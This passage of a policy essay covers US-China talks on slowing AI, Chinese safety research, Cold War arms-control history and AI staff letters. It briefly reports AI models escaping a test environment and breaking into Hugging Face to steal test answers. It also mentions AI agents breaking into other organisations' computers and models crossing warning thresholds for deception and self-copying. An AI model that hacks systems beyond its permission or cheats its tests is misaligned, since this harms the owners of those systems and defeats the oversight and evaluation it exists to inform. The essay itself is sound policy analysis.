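Chips would be high on Beijing's list. In May 2026 Washington allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, but wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) explains that China didn't see this as much of a concession, because the conditions raised fears of tampering and back doors, and accepting them would have acknowledged Washington's right to set the rules. The Fudan researchers think chips are the easiest way to check whether either side is sincere about AI talks. They also expect China to keep building its own supply, which made up more than 41% of domestic AI chip shipments in 2025. Access to American chips would therefore be worth less to Beijing each year, so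 Washington has more to gain by offering it soon.

Beijing also wants to help write the rules. It has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, although *AI Safety in China #23*, from the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, found details of it sparse. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in September, Xi invited members to join the organisation and proposed a community for open-source AI, according to InternetUA's *ШІ загрожує безпеці Китаю* (2026). The open-source proposal would complicate a slowdown. Once a company has released a model's weights, no inspector can get them back, so an agreement would probably have to restrict open releases of the most capable models. China would then lose one of its best ways of winning support in poorer countries.

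Washington could also offer something to address Chen Yixin's worry about American hacking tools. China Books Review proposes giving a negotiated list of important Chinese firms tightly controlled access to Mythos so that they could find the flaws in their own software. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests. This would protect Chinese infrastructure without selling China any chips, but the firms would have to show their code to Americans, and security officials on both sides would hate it.

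The same essay argues that a serious conversation about control is probably not possible until China's AI is about as capable as America's. The argument is based on the nuclear precedent, with China in the Soviet Union's role. Anthropic hopes the opposite, that talks will go best while the United States is far ahead. Beijing's behaviour so far fits the essay slightly better, because although Beijing has joined talks while behind, it has not offered to limit anything.

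### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, as concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." His claim could be partly true, since Chinese companies might want superintelligence without their government planning to use it to dominate the world.

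He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon and think current methods probably won't be enough to reach it. They add that the leadership has not made AGI a national target and that there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. When Chinese models caught up in 2024, the government responded by pushing harder for AI adoption. Transformer adds that the AI Plus plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence and that the government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state-led sprint would require. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more naturally as "general-purpose AI", and several leading Chinese scientists believe AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

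In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* account cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

Much of this case comes from a small circle. The *Transformer* article is based on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh. The article does criticise research centres that *Transformer*'s main funder pays for, which makes it harder to dismiss as partisan. Age is a bigger problem, because Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote before the new five-year plan and before Chinese officials saw from Mythos what a frontier model could do to their networks.

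The best-known evidence against them is a September 2025 speech in which Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI inevitable and described a three-stage route to superintelligence. AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself by building the infrastructure to retrain itself and upgrading its own design. Afra, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, thought this was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. Wu repeated the roadmap that November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen (zhangxinyue, 2025), so he evidently didn't expect trouble from the authorities.

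It is less clear how much Alibaba will spend on the idea. According to an editor's note to Afra's column, the company's shares rose on the growth of its cloud business and its investment plans, which gives any chief executive a reason to talk this way. Alibaba plans to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, or about $17 billion a year, while American companies together spend hundreds of billions. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) reports that Wu also expects the company's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, which is growth of about 26% a year. Better chips will get more computing out of each unit of energy, but the planned growth still looks more like that of a fast-growing cloud business than a sprint.

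DeepSeek is a stronger counterexample. In June 2026 it raised about 50 billion yuan from investors, and Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in around 20 billion of his own. He had told the investors that the company cared only about making its models more intelligent. His investment makes that claim more credible, because few people would stake that much of their own money on a goal they didn't believe in. By October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion more (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*).

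Even here the state is not obviously in charge. Observers had expected China's national chip fund to lead the June round, but Liang led it himself, partly to keep control of the company's direction. But the government clearly regards such people as strategic assets. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

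Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about the Chinese government and too sweeping about Chinese companies. In handling the H200, Chinese officials seem to have cared more about not depending on Nvidia than about getting good chips. A government that believed it had two or three years to win a decisive contest would surely have taken every good chip it could get, whatever the conditions. Rendall and colleagues are careful to say that China isn't behaving like a racer "at any rate in public", and a secret programme is conceivable. But it would need a large part of the country's scarce advanced chips, and Chinese companies would notice if theirs disappeared.

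The distinction may offer an American official limited comfort, because a company that chases AGI for its own reasons and trails by seven or eight months could build the same dangerous system as a national project. But it does change the prospects for a deal. If Beijing has no plan to win, an American promise to slow down wouldn't hand victory to a government already organised to seize it.

### How seriously Beijing takes catastrophe

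Chinese research on the dangers of advanced AI is growing from a small base. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier safety, a large share of them from 11 groups. Thorbecke cites more recent figures from Concordia showing that monthly output rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Companies have been slower. In the past year, five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with at least one model, up from three of 13 in 2025, though the two counts cover different lists of companies.

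The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the most substantial testing. In July 2025 it published a framework, written with Concordia, and a set of tests on leading Chinese and American models. The tests covered seven dangers, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, deception, self-copying and uncontrolled AI research. For each, the laboratory set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line at which developers should stop. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and a few reasoning models crossed it for self-copying or deception. For most models, the laboratory couldn't rule out that they had crossed the yellow line in biology and chemistry.

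Those results are well over a year old. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August 2026 that several models had crossed a key threshold on Concordia's own risk monitor. An agreement would need tests like these, and a Chinese state institution has shown that it can run them and is willing to publish the results.

The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also has a role in government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that he chairs the AI safety group of TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. His deputies include people from the national cyber emergency centre and a research institute of the police ministry. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for efforts to anticipate frontier risks and for countries to recognise each other's test results.

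The standards deal mostly with more immediate problems. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a report on AI agents proposed eight new standards and focused mainly on leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also included limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which may reflect concern about loss of control. Emergency guidelines from a standards body mention frontier risks only briefly, and the AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law creates no new duties.

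A major state-affiliated think tank, whose assessment is summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, may come closest to the official view. It accepted that AGI could escape human control but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it thought such an escape unlikely in the near term. In the simplified game-theory example, the perceived risk mattered far more than the size of the prize. If the think tank speaks for the leadership, changing Beijing's estimate of the risk would do more for an agreement than any concession on chips. However, the assessment predates the summer of 2026, when American AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

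Senior Chinese leaders have become more visible on the subject. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that one of the country's top seven officials warned early that year against unchecked global competition in AI. Xi attended the annual AI conference in Shanghai for the first time in July 2026. This visibility is weak evidence of commitment, however. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government probably backed China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and that its immediate priority was growth.

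Many in Beijing also suspect that "AI safety" is an excuse to hold China back. In his Shanghai speech Xi asked for AI to stay under human control and, as Thorbecke reports, objected to "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. Chen Yixin was more direct, warning that countries that lead in AI could use national security as a pretext to control technology and monopolise standards.

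They have some grounds for this suspicion. Anthropic, the American company that talks most about catastrophe, also campaigns hardest for chip controls. The international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, even though the academy had hosted Western scientists for talks on these dangers. The suspicion is hardest on Chinese people who agree with the warnings. Samm Sacks, an American China specialist, told *Transformer* about a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the Trump administration had announced a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant complained that the announcement made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails at home.

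### Talks without negotiators

Track 2 dialogue exists because of people like that participant. In it, scientists, scholars and former officials from rival countries talk without negotiating for their governments. In Track 1.5 dialogue, serving officials also join in a private capacity. Thorbecke counts a dozen Track 1.5 and Track 2 discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023.

The longest-running series on AI and international security brings together Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution. It has held 14 rounds since October 2019, about one every six months, and it continued through the years when the governments weren't talking about AI. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who then ran Brookings, led the early work. Each side has published research reports, and there are also three reports on terminology, which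 are useful because the Chinese word for safety also means security. According to Xiao and colleagues, such talks have covered loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and confidence-building measures.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more scientific, and more alarmed. They began in England in October 2023 and have since met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell are the best-known Western participants, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, is the most prominent Chinese one. In Beijing in March 2024 the group agreed on five red lines:

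- no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval
- none should take actions that unduly increase its own power
- none should help people build weapons of mass destruction
- none should carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own
- none should be able to mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things

In Venice that September, the scientists asked states to make emergency agreements with each other and developers to prove that their most capable models were safe. These statements are much closer to a treaty than anything the two governments have signed. They also show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on which capabilities are dangerous.

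### Whether governments listened

It is hard to show that an unofficial meeting changed an official text. Participants like to think their meeting did, and officials rarely say where they got an idea. The case for influence is reasonably good if the idea came up in the talks first, the government did not already hold that position, and nobody more powerful was pressing for it.

The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is the usual example of unofficial talks influencing governments. Brookings traces the statement partly to such talks, but it co-hosted them, so it has an interest in showing that they worked. American officials had also been pressing China to make this commitment, so official diplomacy is a simpler explanation for the wording. The unofficial talks may still have contributed by helping Chinese experts explain to their own government that the proposal wasn't a trap,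 but only Chinese records or memoirs could confirm that.

The five red lines are even harder to trace. In September 2025, 18 months after the Beijing meeting, TC260 added preventing loss of control to the principles in its AI safety framework. But China had signed the Bletchley declaration, which mentioned the same danger, in 2023, and American companies were testing their models for most of the abilities the red lines cover. An official could have picked up the idea from any of these sources.

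Experts' influence on the Chinese state is easier to trace through their careers than through documents. Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the government on AI, discussed self-improving AI with Bengio at a forum in Shanghai in July 2026, and Zhou now leads the group that drafts Chinese safety standards. His proposal for mutual recognition of test results is so far only his own suggestion, but it is specific enough that if it appeared in a Chinese standard or a joint text with Washington, the experts' influence would be easy to see.

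Participants in Track 2 dialogue can't commit anyone to anything. The Chinese participants also have to stay within what the Party permits, so their American colleagues can't easily tell a personal worry from an approved message. Governments may like these nonbinding talks because they can cite them as proof of concern while their companies carry on. These limits don't make the talks worthless, but the number of rounds is a poor measure of their success. One round after which a Chinese official asked for a new test would have achieved more than fourteen in which each side repeated its government's position.

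The link between the unofficial talks and government may now be weaker on the American side. In China, some of the scientists who attend these meetings also advise ministries and write standards. In Washington, the Treasury runs the official AI talks, and there is little sign that it consults the people who have spent seven years in the unofficial ones. Contact with Chinese experts can also be politically risky. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill in spring 2026 to call for international cooperation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", Transformer reports. A few weeks later, Trump agreed in Beijing to official talks on the same subject.

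## How Cold War leaders came to accept arms control

Today's unofficial talks on AI resemble the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. The Pugwash scientists' achievements are easier to judge because the American and Soviet governments have since released many of their records. In 1972 the two countries gave up nationwide missile defences, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles. Both times, leaders who had committed themselves to an arms race accepted limits they had earlier resisted.

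### Why a shield could make the race worse

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both working on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. Many American scientists thought ABMs would speed up the arms race. Suppose Soviet planners believe they must be able to land 100 warheads on American cities to deter an attack. If they fear that American ABMs would stop half their warheads, they will build 200. If the ABMs then stop only a fifth, 160 warheads will hit American cities, compared with 100 if the United States had built no ABMs.

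A missile shield could also make a crisis more dangerous. A country with a shield might hope to destroy most of its enemy's missiles in a surprise attack and stop the few fired in return. The enemy would know this and have a reason to fire first. As Cameron (2025) explains in *Negotiating Primacy*, the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in 1961 that arms control should reduce the advantage of striking first.

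President Lyndon Johnson heard the scientists' case on 4 January 1967, in a discussion his aide Walt Rostow recorded in the White House memo *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967). The military chiefs wanted missile defences for 25 cities, which Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, expected to cost $40 billion over ten years. All four presidential science advisers since 1957 attended, and none supported the plan. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, had spent much of his career on air and missile defences and had concluded that the offence would always win. McNamara also thought the Soviet response would more than cancel out the protection. According to the memo, Johnson summed up the disagreement by saying that the chiefs wanted to go all the way, while "the scientists say No".

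Johnson had his own reasons to consider arms control. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, notes that he was already paying for the Vietnam War and his domestic programmes, and that he feared conservatives would punish him if he limited missile defences without getting anything from Moscow. A treaty would let him limit spending on missile defences and get Soviet concessions in return.

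### From Pugwash to Glassboro

American scientists had already made the argument to Soviet colleagues. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann wrote a paper on missile defence and the arms race for the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. A smaller Soviet-American group, named after the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, met for ten years from 1965.

According to an American official's notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told British ministers in London in February 1967 that he fully understood how one side's defences stimulate the other to build more offensive weapons. He still objected to limiting defences alone, because he thought the money saved would go into missiles, and he called this a philosophy of "killing people in the cheapest possible way".

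Johnson and McNamara tried to change Kosygin's mind that June at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, officially summarized in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. Over lunch McNamara proposed limits on both offensive and defensive weapons, and Kosygin said he could agree if the talks covered the whole arms race. But that afternoon he was still complaining about a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper. Two days later he said he saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled. Johnson asked repeatedly when and where McNamara could meet Soviet officials, but never got a date. The National Security Archive (2021), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes Kosygin as "bemused" by McNamara's lunchtime talk, though the argument can't have been new to him.

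The scientists hadn't fully persuaded leaders in Washington either. In a September 1967 speech, McNamara warned of the dangers of an arms race in missile defences but also announced a limited defence against China. Moscow eventually agreed to talks, but Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, on the eve of the announcement, as the State Department's Office of the Historian recounts. Johnson left office without starting negotiations.

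### The treaty Nixon signed

Richard Nixon had promised voters strategic superiority and wanted a missile shield. In March 1969 his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed a dozen sites for it across the country. By then the scientists had taken their case to Congress and the public. George Kistiakowsky, one of the former science advisers at Johnson's meeting, told The Harvard Crimson in 1972 that similar battles in earlier years had been fought entirely in secret. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on money for the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie.

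Maurer shows that this vote changed the Pentagon's position but not its beliefs. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, still thought that American technology would eventually produce a much better shield than the Soviets could build. But they concluded that Congress wouldn't pay for 12 sites soon, and nothing prevented Moscow from building as many as it liked. So they began to support a strict limit, which would hold the Soviets to the number of sites that Congress would allow. Officials at the State Department and the arms control agency wanted a limit because they thought shields were dangerous. In April 1970 Washington proposed one or two sites for each country, and Moscow immediately accepted the principle.

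Laird and Packard soon regretted it. When senators seemed willing to fund more sites, the Pentagon pushed for a treaty that would give the United States four and the Soviet Union one. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, decided that Moscow would accept only equal numbers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites, which they later cut to one. It also allowed research and let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Pentagon officials had insisted on a withdrawal clause because they expected the technology to improve. The United States used the clause in December 2001 to announce its withdrawal.

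### How much the experts mattered

Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gives a central role to American arms control specialists. He calls them an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. In his account, they developed the theory, the US government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), pays more attention to groups that linked the two countries, such as Pugwash, and to their influence on Soviet leaders. Herbert Abrams (2001), in a review also titled *Unarmed Forces*, finds Evangelista's case powerful, but Abrams was not a neutral judge because he had helped found one of the groups the book credits.

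The timing partly supports both accounts. Americans presented the theory at Pugwash in 1964, Kosygin could explain it in 1967, and his government accepted tight limits in 1970. But Adler lists other reasons for Moscow to sign: it thought the Americans were winning the technological race, and it wanted recognition as an equal, better relations with the West and money for the civilian economy. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), the Soviet general Nikolai Detinov said the treaty freed resources for new missiles carrying several warheads each. A government could sign for that reason without believing that missile defences cause arms races.

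American motives were just as mixed. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of Paul Nitze, who represented the Pentagon at the talks, argues that Nixon and Kissinger wanted a deal mainly to improve relations with Moscow and cared little about its details. LSE's *The Double Game*, a summary of an earlier book by Cameron, says that Presidents John F. Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon all used strategic language to hide their real beliefs. A speech that repeats the experts' theory is therefore weak evidence that the speaker accepted it.

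The experts' clearest achievement was having an argument and a proposal ready when politicians needed them. They also helped turn half the Senate against the missile shield, and Laird's change of position depended on that vote.

### Reagan and the treaty of 1987

Before Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, he had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated. By the end of 1987, he had signed one that went further than any of them.

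| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan offers to cancel new American missiles in Europe if Moscow scraps its own medium-range missiles (the "zero option") |
| June 1982 | Nearly a million people march against the arms race in New York |
| March 1983 | Reagan calls the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announces the Strategic Defense Initiative, a new missile shield |
| October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas |
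| November 1983 | NATO holds Able Archer, a nuclear command exercise; American missiles arrive in Europe and Soviet negotiators walk out |
| January 1984 | Reagan gives a speech calling for dialogue and a better working relationship with Moscow |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| October 1986 | Reagan and Gorbachev discuss abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik, but fail to agree over the shield |
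| February 1987 | Gorbachev stops insisting on limits to the shield as a condition for a deal on medium-range missiles |
| December 1987 | The two leaders sign the treaty |

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each side counted the other's missiles and watched them being destroyed. For 13 years they could also visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 by the end. American inspectors lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk, where they checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

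Moscow had resisted foreign inspectors for decades, so this was a major change. Washington had asked for the right to inspect almost anywhere, but it narrowed the demand in August 1987, when Moscow seemed ready to agree and American officials faced the prospect of Soviet inspections at their own secret sites.

### Four explanations and the order of events

The historian Lawrence Wittner credits public pressure. The nuclear freeze movement wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that polls in 1983 found average support of 72% for a freeze, and that voters had approved it in nine of the ten states that held referendums in 1982. Reagan's staff took the movement seriously enough to organise officials from across the government to campaign against it. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced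 a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought."

The best evidence for Wittner's argument is a remark in which Reagan himself connected a new policy to political pressure. In autumn 1983, he was talking with George Shultz, his secretary of state. If things got "hotter and hotter" and arms control remained an issue, Reagan said, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

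Public pressure explains the Reagan administration's early moves toward arms control better than it explains the 1987 treaty. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, finds that the freeze movement led the administration to start talks sooner than it had planned, but never got its own proposal adopted. He also finds that protest has little effect on the details once serious negotiations begin. By 1987 Reagan had won a second term and the freeze movement had dwindled, so he had much less to fear from it than in 1982.

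Protest did, however, help produce the zero option, which Reagan recalled came from "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where crowds were marching against the American missiles. An article by Wittner on the History News Network quotes an account in which some of the offer's designers expected Moscow to refuse, which would have let the missiles go ahead. Six years later, Gorbachev accepted its main terms. The Nation's *The Peace Movement Won the INF Treaty* therefore has a point, but its title leaves out Gorbachev. Peterson's *Peace through strength* (2011) is fairer. It questions how much credit Wittner gives the movement, but also criticises Reagan's historians for playing down the threat it posed to him.

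Another explanation is that Reagan came to fear an accidental war. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he wrote that *The Day After* left him "greatly depressed", but he concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. On 18 November, a week after Able Archer ended, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them America had no such intention. In the same entry he dismissed the film as "propaganda" and planned to use it to argue for his existing policy.

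It is uncertain how dangerous Able Archer was. The CIA's *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots* confirms that Soviet air forces in Central Europe went on unusually high alert. But *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) finds that Warsaw Pact observers were calm about the exercise, and that the Soviet programme for detecting a surprise attack was far from ready. According to the National Security Archive, Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, later concluded that the Soviets probably thought the situation was very dangerous, even if they expected no immediate attack.

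Reagan was influenced by what he believed about the Soviet reaction, and the evidence on that is also inconsistent. According to the National Security Archive, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled in a 2009 interview that the reaction was on the president's mind during a trip to Asia that November. Yet in 1988, according to War on the Rocks, McFarlane had said that Reagan saw reports of Soviet alarm as part of a Soviet "war-scare" campaign. The alarm may well explain the gentler tone of the January 1984 speech, although an election year was also beginning. It can't explain why the administration wanted talks. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV* dates Reagan's four-part Soviet agenda, which included arms control, to January 1983, before the film and the exercise.

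The American military build-up under Reagan may have been necessary for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but it wasn't enough to bring the treaty about. Reagan's admirers often credit the build-up with forcing Moscow to give in, and it did give Moscow something to gain from a deal, because the new missiles in Europe could hit Soviet targets within minutes. But Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the Soviet Union before Gorbachev, faced the same missiles and made no comparable concession.

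The remaining explanation, the change of leadership in Moscow, fits the dates best. Gorbachev accepted far larger cuts than he asked of the Americans, admitted inspectors and gave up the condition that had blocked a deal. Reagan changed much less between 1985 and 1987. He refused at Reykjavik to confine his missile defense program to the laboratory, and he still hadn't agreed to do so when he signed the treaty.

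Cameron doubts that Reagan reversed course at all. He finds that in the parallel talks on long-range weapons, the administration adopted the language of stability to push for cuts in the Soviet missiles it feared most, while leaving America's own high-technology weapons mostly unrestricted. If he is right, Reagan came to see negotiation as another way to compete. That would make the case more relevant to Washington today, because it would show that a president can sign a far-reaching treaty while still believing he is in a race.

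### Persuasion, advisers and succession

Someone who wants a government to change course can try to persuade its leader, change whom the leader listens to, or replace the leader. The two episodes include all three approaches, with different results.

Persuasion alone has the weakest record. Kosygin understood the case against missile defences and still disagreed, and *The Day After* upset Reagan without changing his conclusions. Leaders seem to have changed their positions most when an argument supported something they already wanted. Johnson needed to save money, and Knopf sees some evidence that the freeze movement brought out Reagan's existing anti-nuclear leanings.

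New advisers helped, partly by pressing an argument on Reagan for years. Shultz became secretary of state in 1982, and McFarlane replaced the more hawkish William Clark as national security adviser in October 1983. Jack Matlock, a diplomat who knew the Soviet Union well, joined the White House staff that year and helped draft the January 1984 speech. In the same diary entry where he called the Soviets paranoid, Reagan wrote of talking to Shultz about "a little in house group of experts" to open channels to Moscow. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary and main sceptic in the cabinet, resigned shortly before the signing in 1987. But Reagan had kept both Shultz and Weinberger for five years, so whose advice prevailed also depended on what he wanted.

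The turnover in Moscow was greater. Gorbachev replaced Andrei Gromyko, who had been foreign minister for 28 years, with Eduard Shevardnadze. He also brought in Alexander Yakovlev and Anatoly Chernyaev, who favored better relations with the West, and took advice from Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who knew many American scientists. In 1986 Velikhov helped an American environmental group place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, so that outsiders could detect explosions. In February 1987 Yakovlev urged Gorbachev to negotiate over medium-range missiles separately from the dispute over the shield, and Gorbachev announced the change within days.

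This is also the best case for Evangelista's argument about scientists. Abrams attributes Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing partly to such networks, and doubts that it came from the Soviet defence or foreign ministries. Gorbachev said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of scientists and anti-war groups. He was seeking Western support, so his statement is weak evidence, but Velikhov's role shows that at least one of these scientists had real access. The Soviet scientists had held such views for years but gained this kind of influence only after the leader changed.

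A change of leader had the largest effect, but it is the hardest to bring about or predict. The Politburo chose Gorbachev after three Soviet leaders had died in 28 months, and mostly for reasons other than arms control. American scientists and protesters had no say in the choice. Observers also could not reliably tell which new leader would help. Nixon's election in 1968 looked like a setback for arms control, but he went on to sign the treaty Johnson had wanted.

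Laird's case doesn't fit any of the three routes. No one persuaded him that missile shields were dangerous, and he and Nixon both stayed in office. Congress showed that it might not fund an arms race, which made the alternative to a treaty less attractive. Opponents of an arms race can sometimes get a hawk to support a treaty this way without persuading him that they are right.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

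Nuclear weapons could go off by accident, but they couldn't copy themselves or resist their owners, so Cold War leaders could reasonably think their own arsenals protected them and the danger came from the enemy's. A government that fears losing control of AI has reason to worry about its own systems too, which should make restraint easier to accept. But many officials still doubt that AI could escape human control, whereas by 1983 no one doubted that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city. A film about an AI catastrophe would have to persuade these officials that the danger was possible before it could frighten them.

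Nuclear weapons also had little commercial value except to the contractors who built them. Wiesner told The Harvard Crimson that opposition to the ABM had held spending to a couple of billion dollars instead of 40 or 50 billion. A slowdown in AI, by contrast, would cost companies revenue and deprive their customers of better products, so a finance minister who welcomed the 1972 treaty might well oppose an AI agreement. Laird's case would also be harder to repeat, because Congress paid for missile defences, while private investors pay for most frontier AI.

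Missiles were also easier to count than AI models are. Satellites could photograph silos and the large radars that missile defences needed, and inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant could measure trucks. Data centres are visible too, but trained models are easy to copy. The closest Cold War parallel is the number of warheads inside a missile, which satellites couldn't see. The 1972 agreements didn't restrict multiple warheads, partly for that reason and partly because the United States was ahead in them, and both countries went on to build thousands. The title of a history of those negotiations, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, describes the result. A limit on compute alone could similarly divert competition into research, which is why MIRI's draft treaty restricts research too.

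## Warnings from scientists and AI company staff

Many of the people now warning about AI still build it, at competing companies, so officials who hear their warnings also have to judge their motives. Officials had less reason to do so in 1967, when the scientists who told President Johnson that missile defences wouldn't work were not selling missiles.

### The letters of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did. That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published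 its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban and said that no one should build superintelligence without strong public support. *Cheat sheet*, a campaign volunteer's handout for meetings with lawmakers, lists more than 695 scientists and notable figures as supporters of the 2023 statement and over 136,000 people as supporters of the 2025 one.

The three company heads signed only the text that didn't require them to do anything. Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because people could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought the models had become a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, so extra time would be useful.

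### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,324 signers according to Willison (2026). They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Nolan, 2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI research done by AI, in case the world ever needs to. They didn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

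A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

The Institute for Progress examined three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to pace it is a good response. It found evidence for the first. The evaluator METR, for example, used a simple forecasting model to estimate that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But as of August, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in what models can do. The other two claims rest more on argument than on measurement.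 The letter doesn't justify any of its claims in detail.

The institute also complains that "pacing" could mean many different policies. This vagueness probably helped attract signers from rival companies, but it also lets an official praise the letter and do very little. OpenAI helped draft the wording and then endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its employees therefore took less risk by signing than people who publicly contradict their employer.

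### A resignation, an essay and the replies

Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter "AISN #81" (September 2026) reports that he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and that public attention to the danger surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

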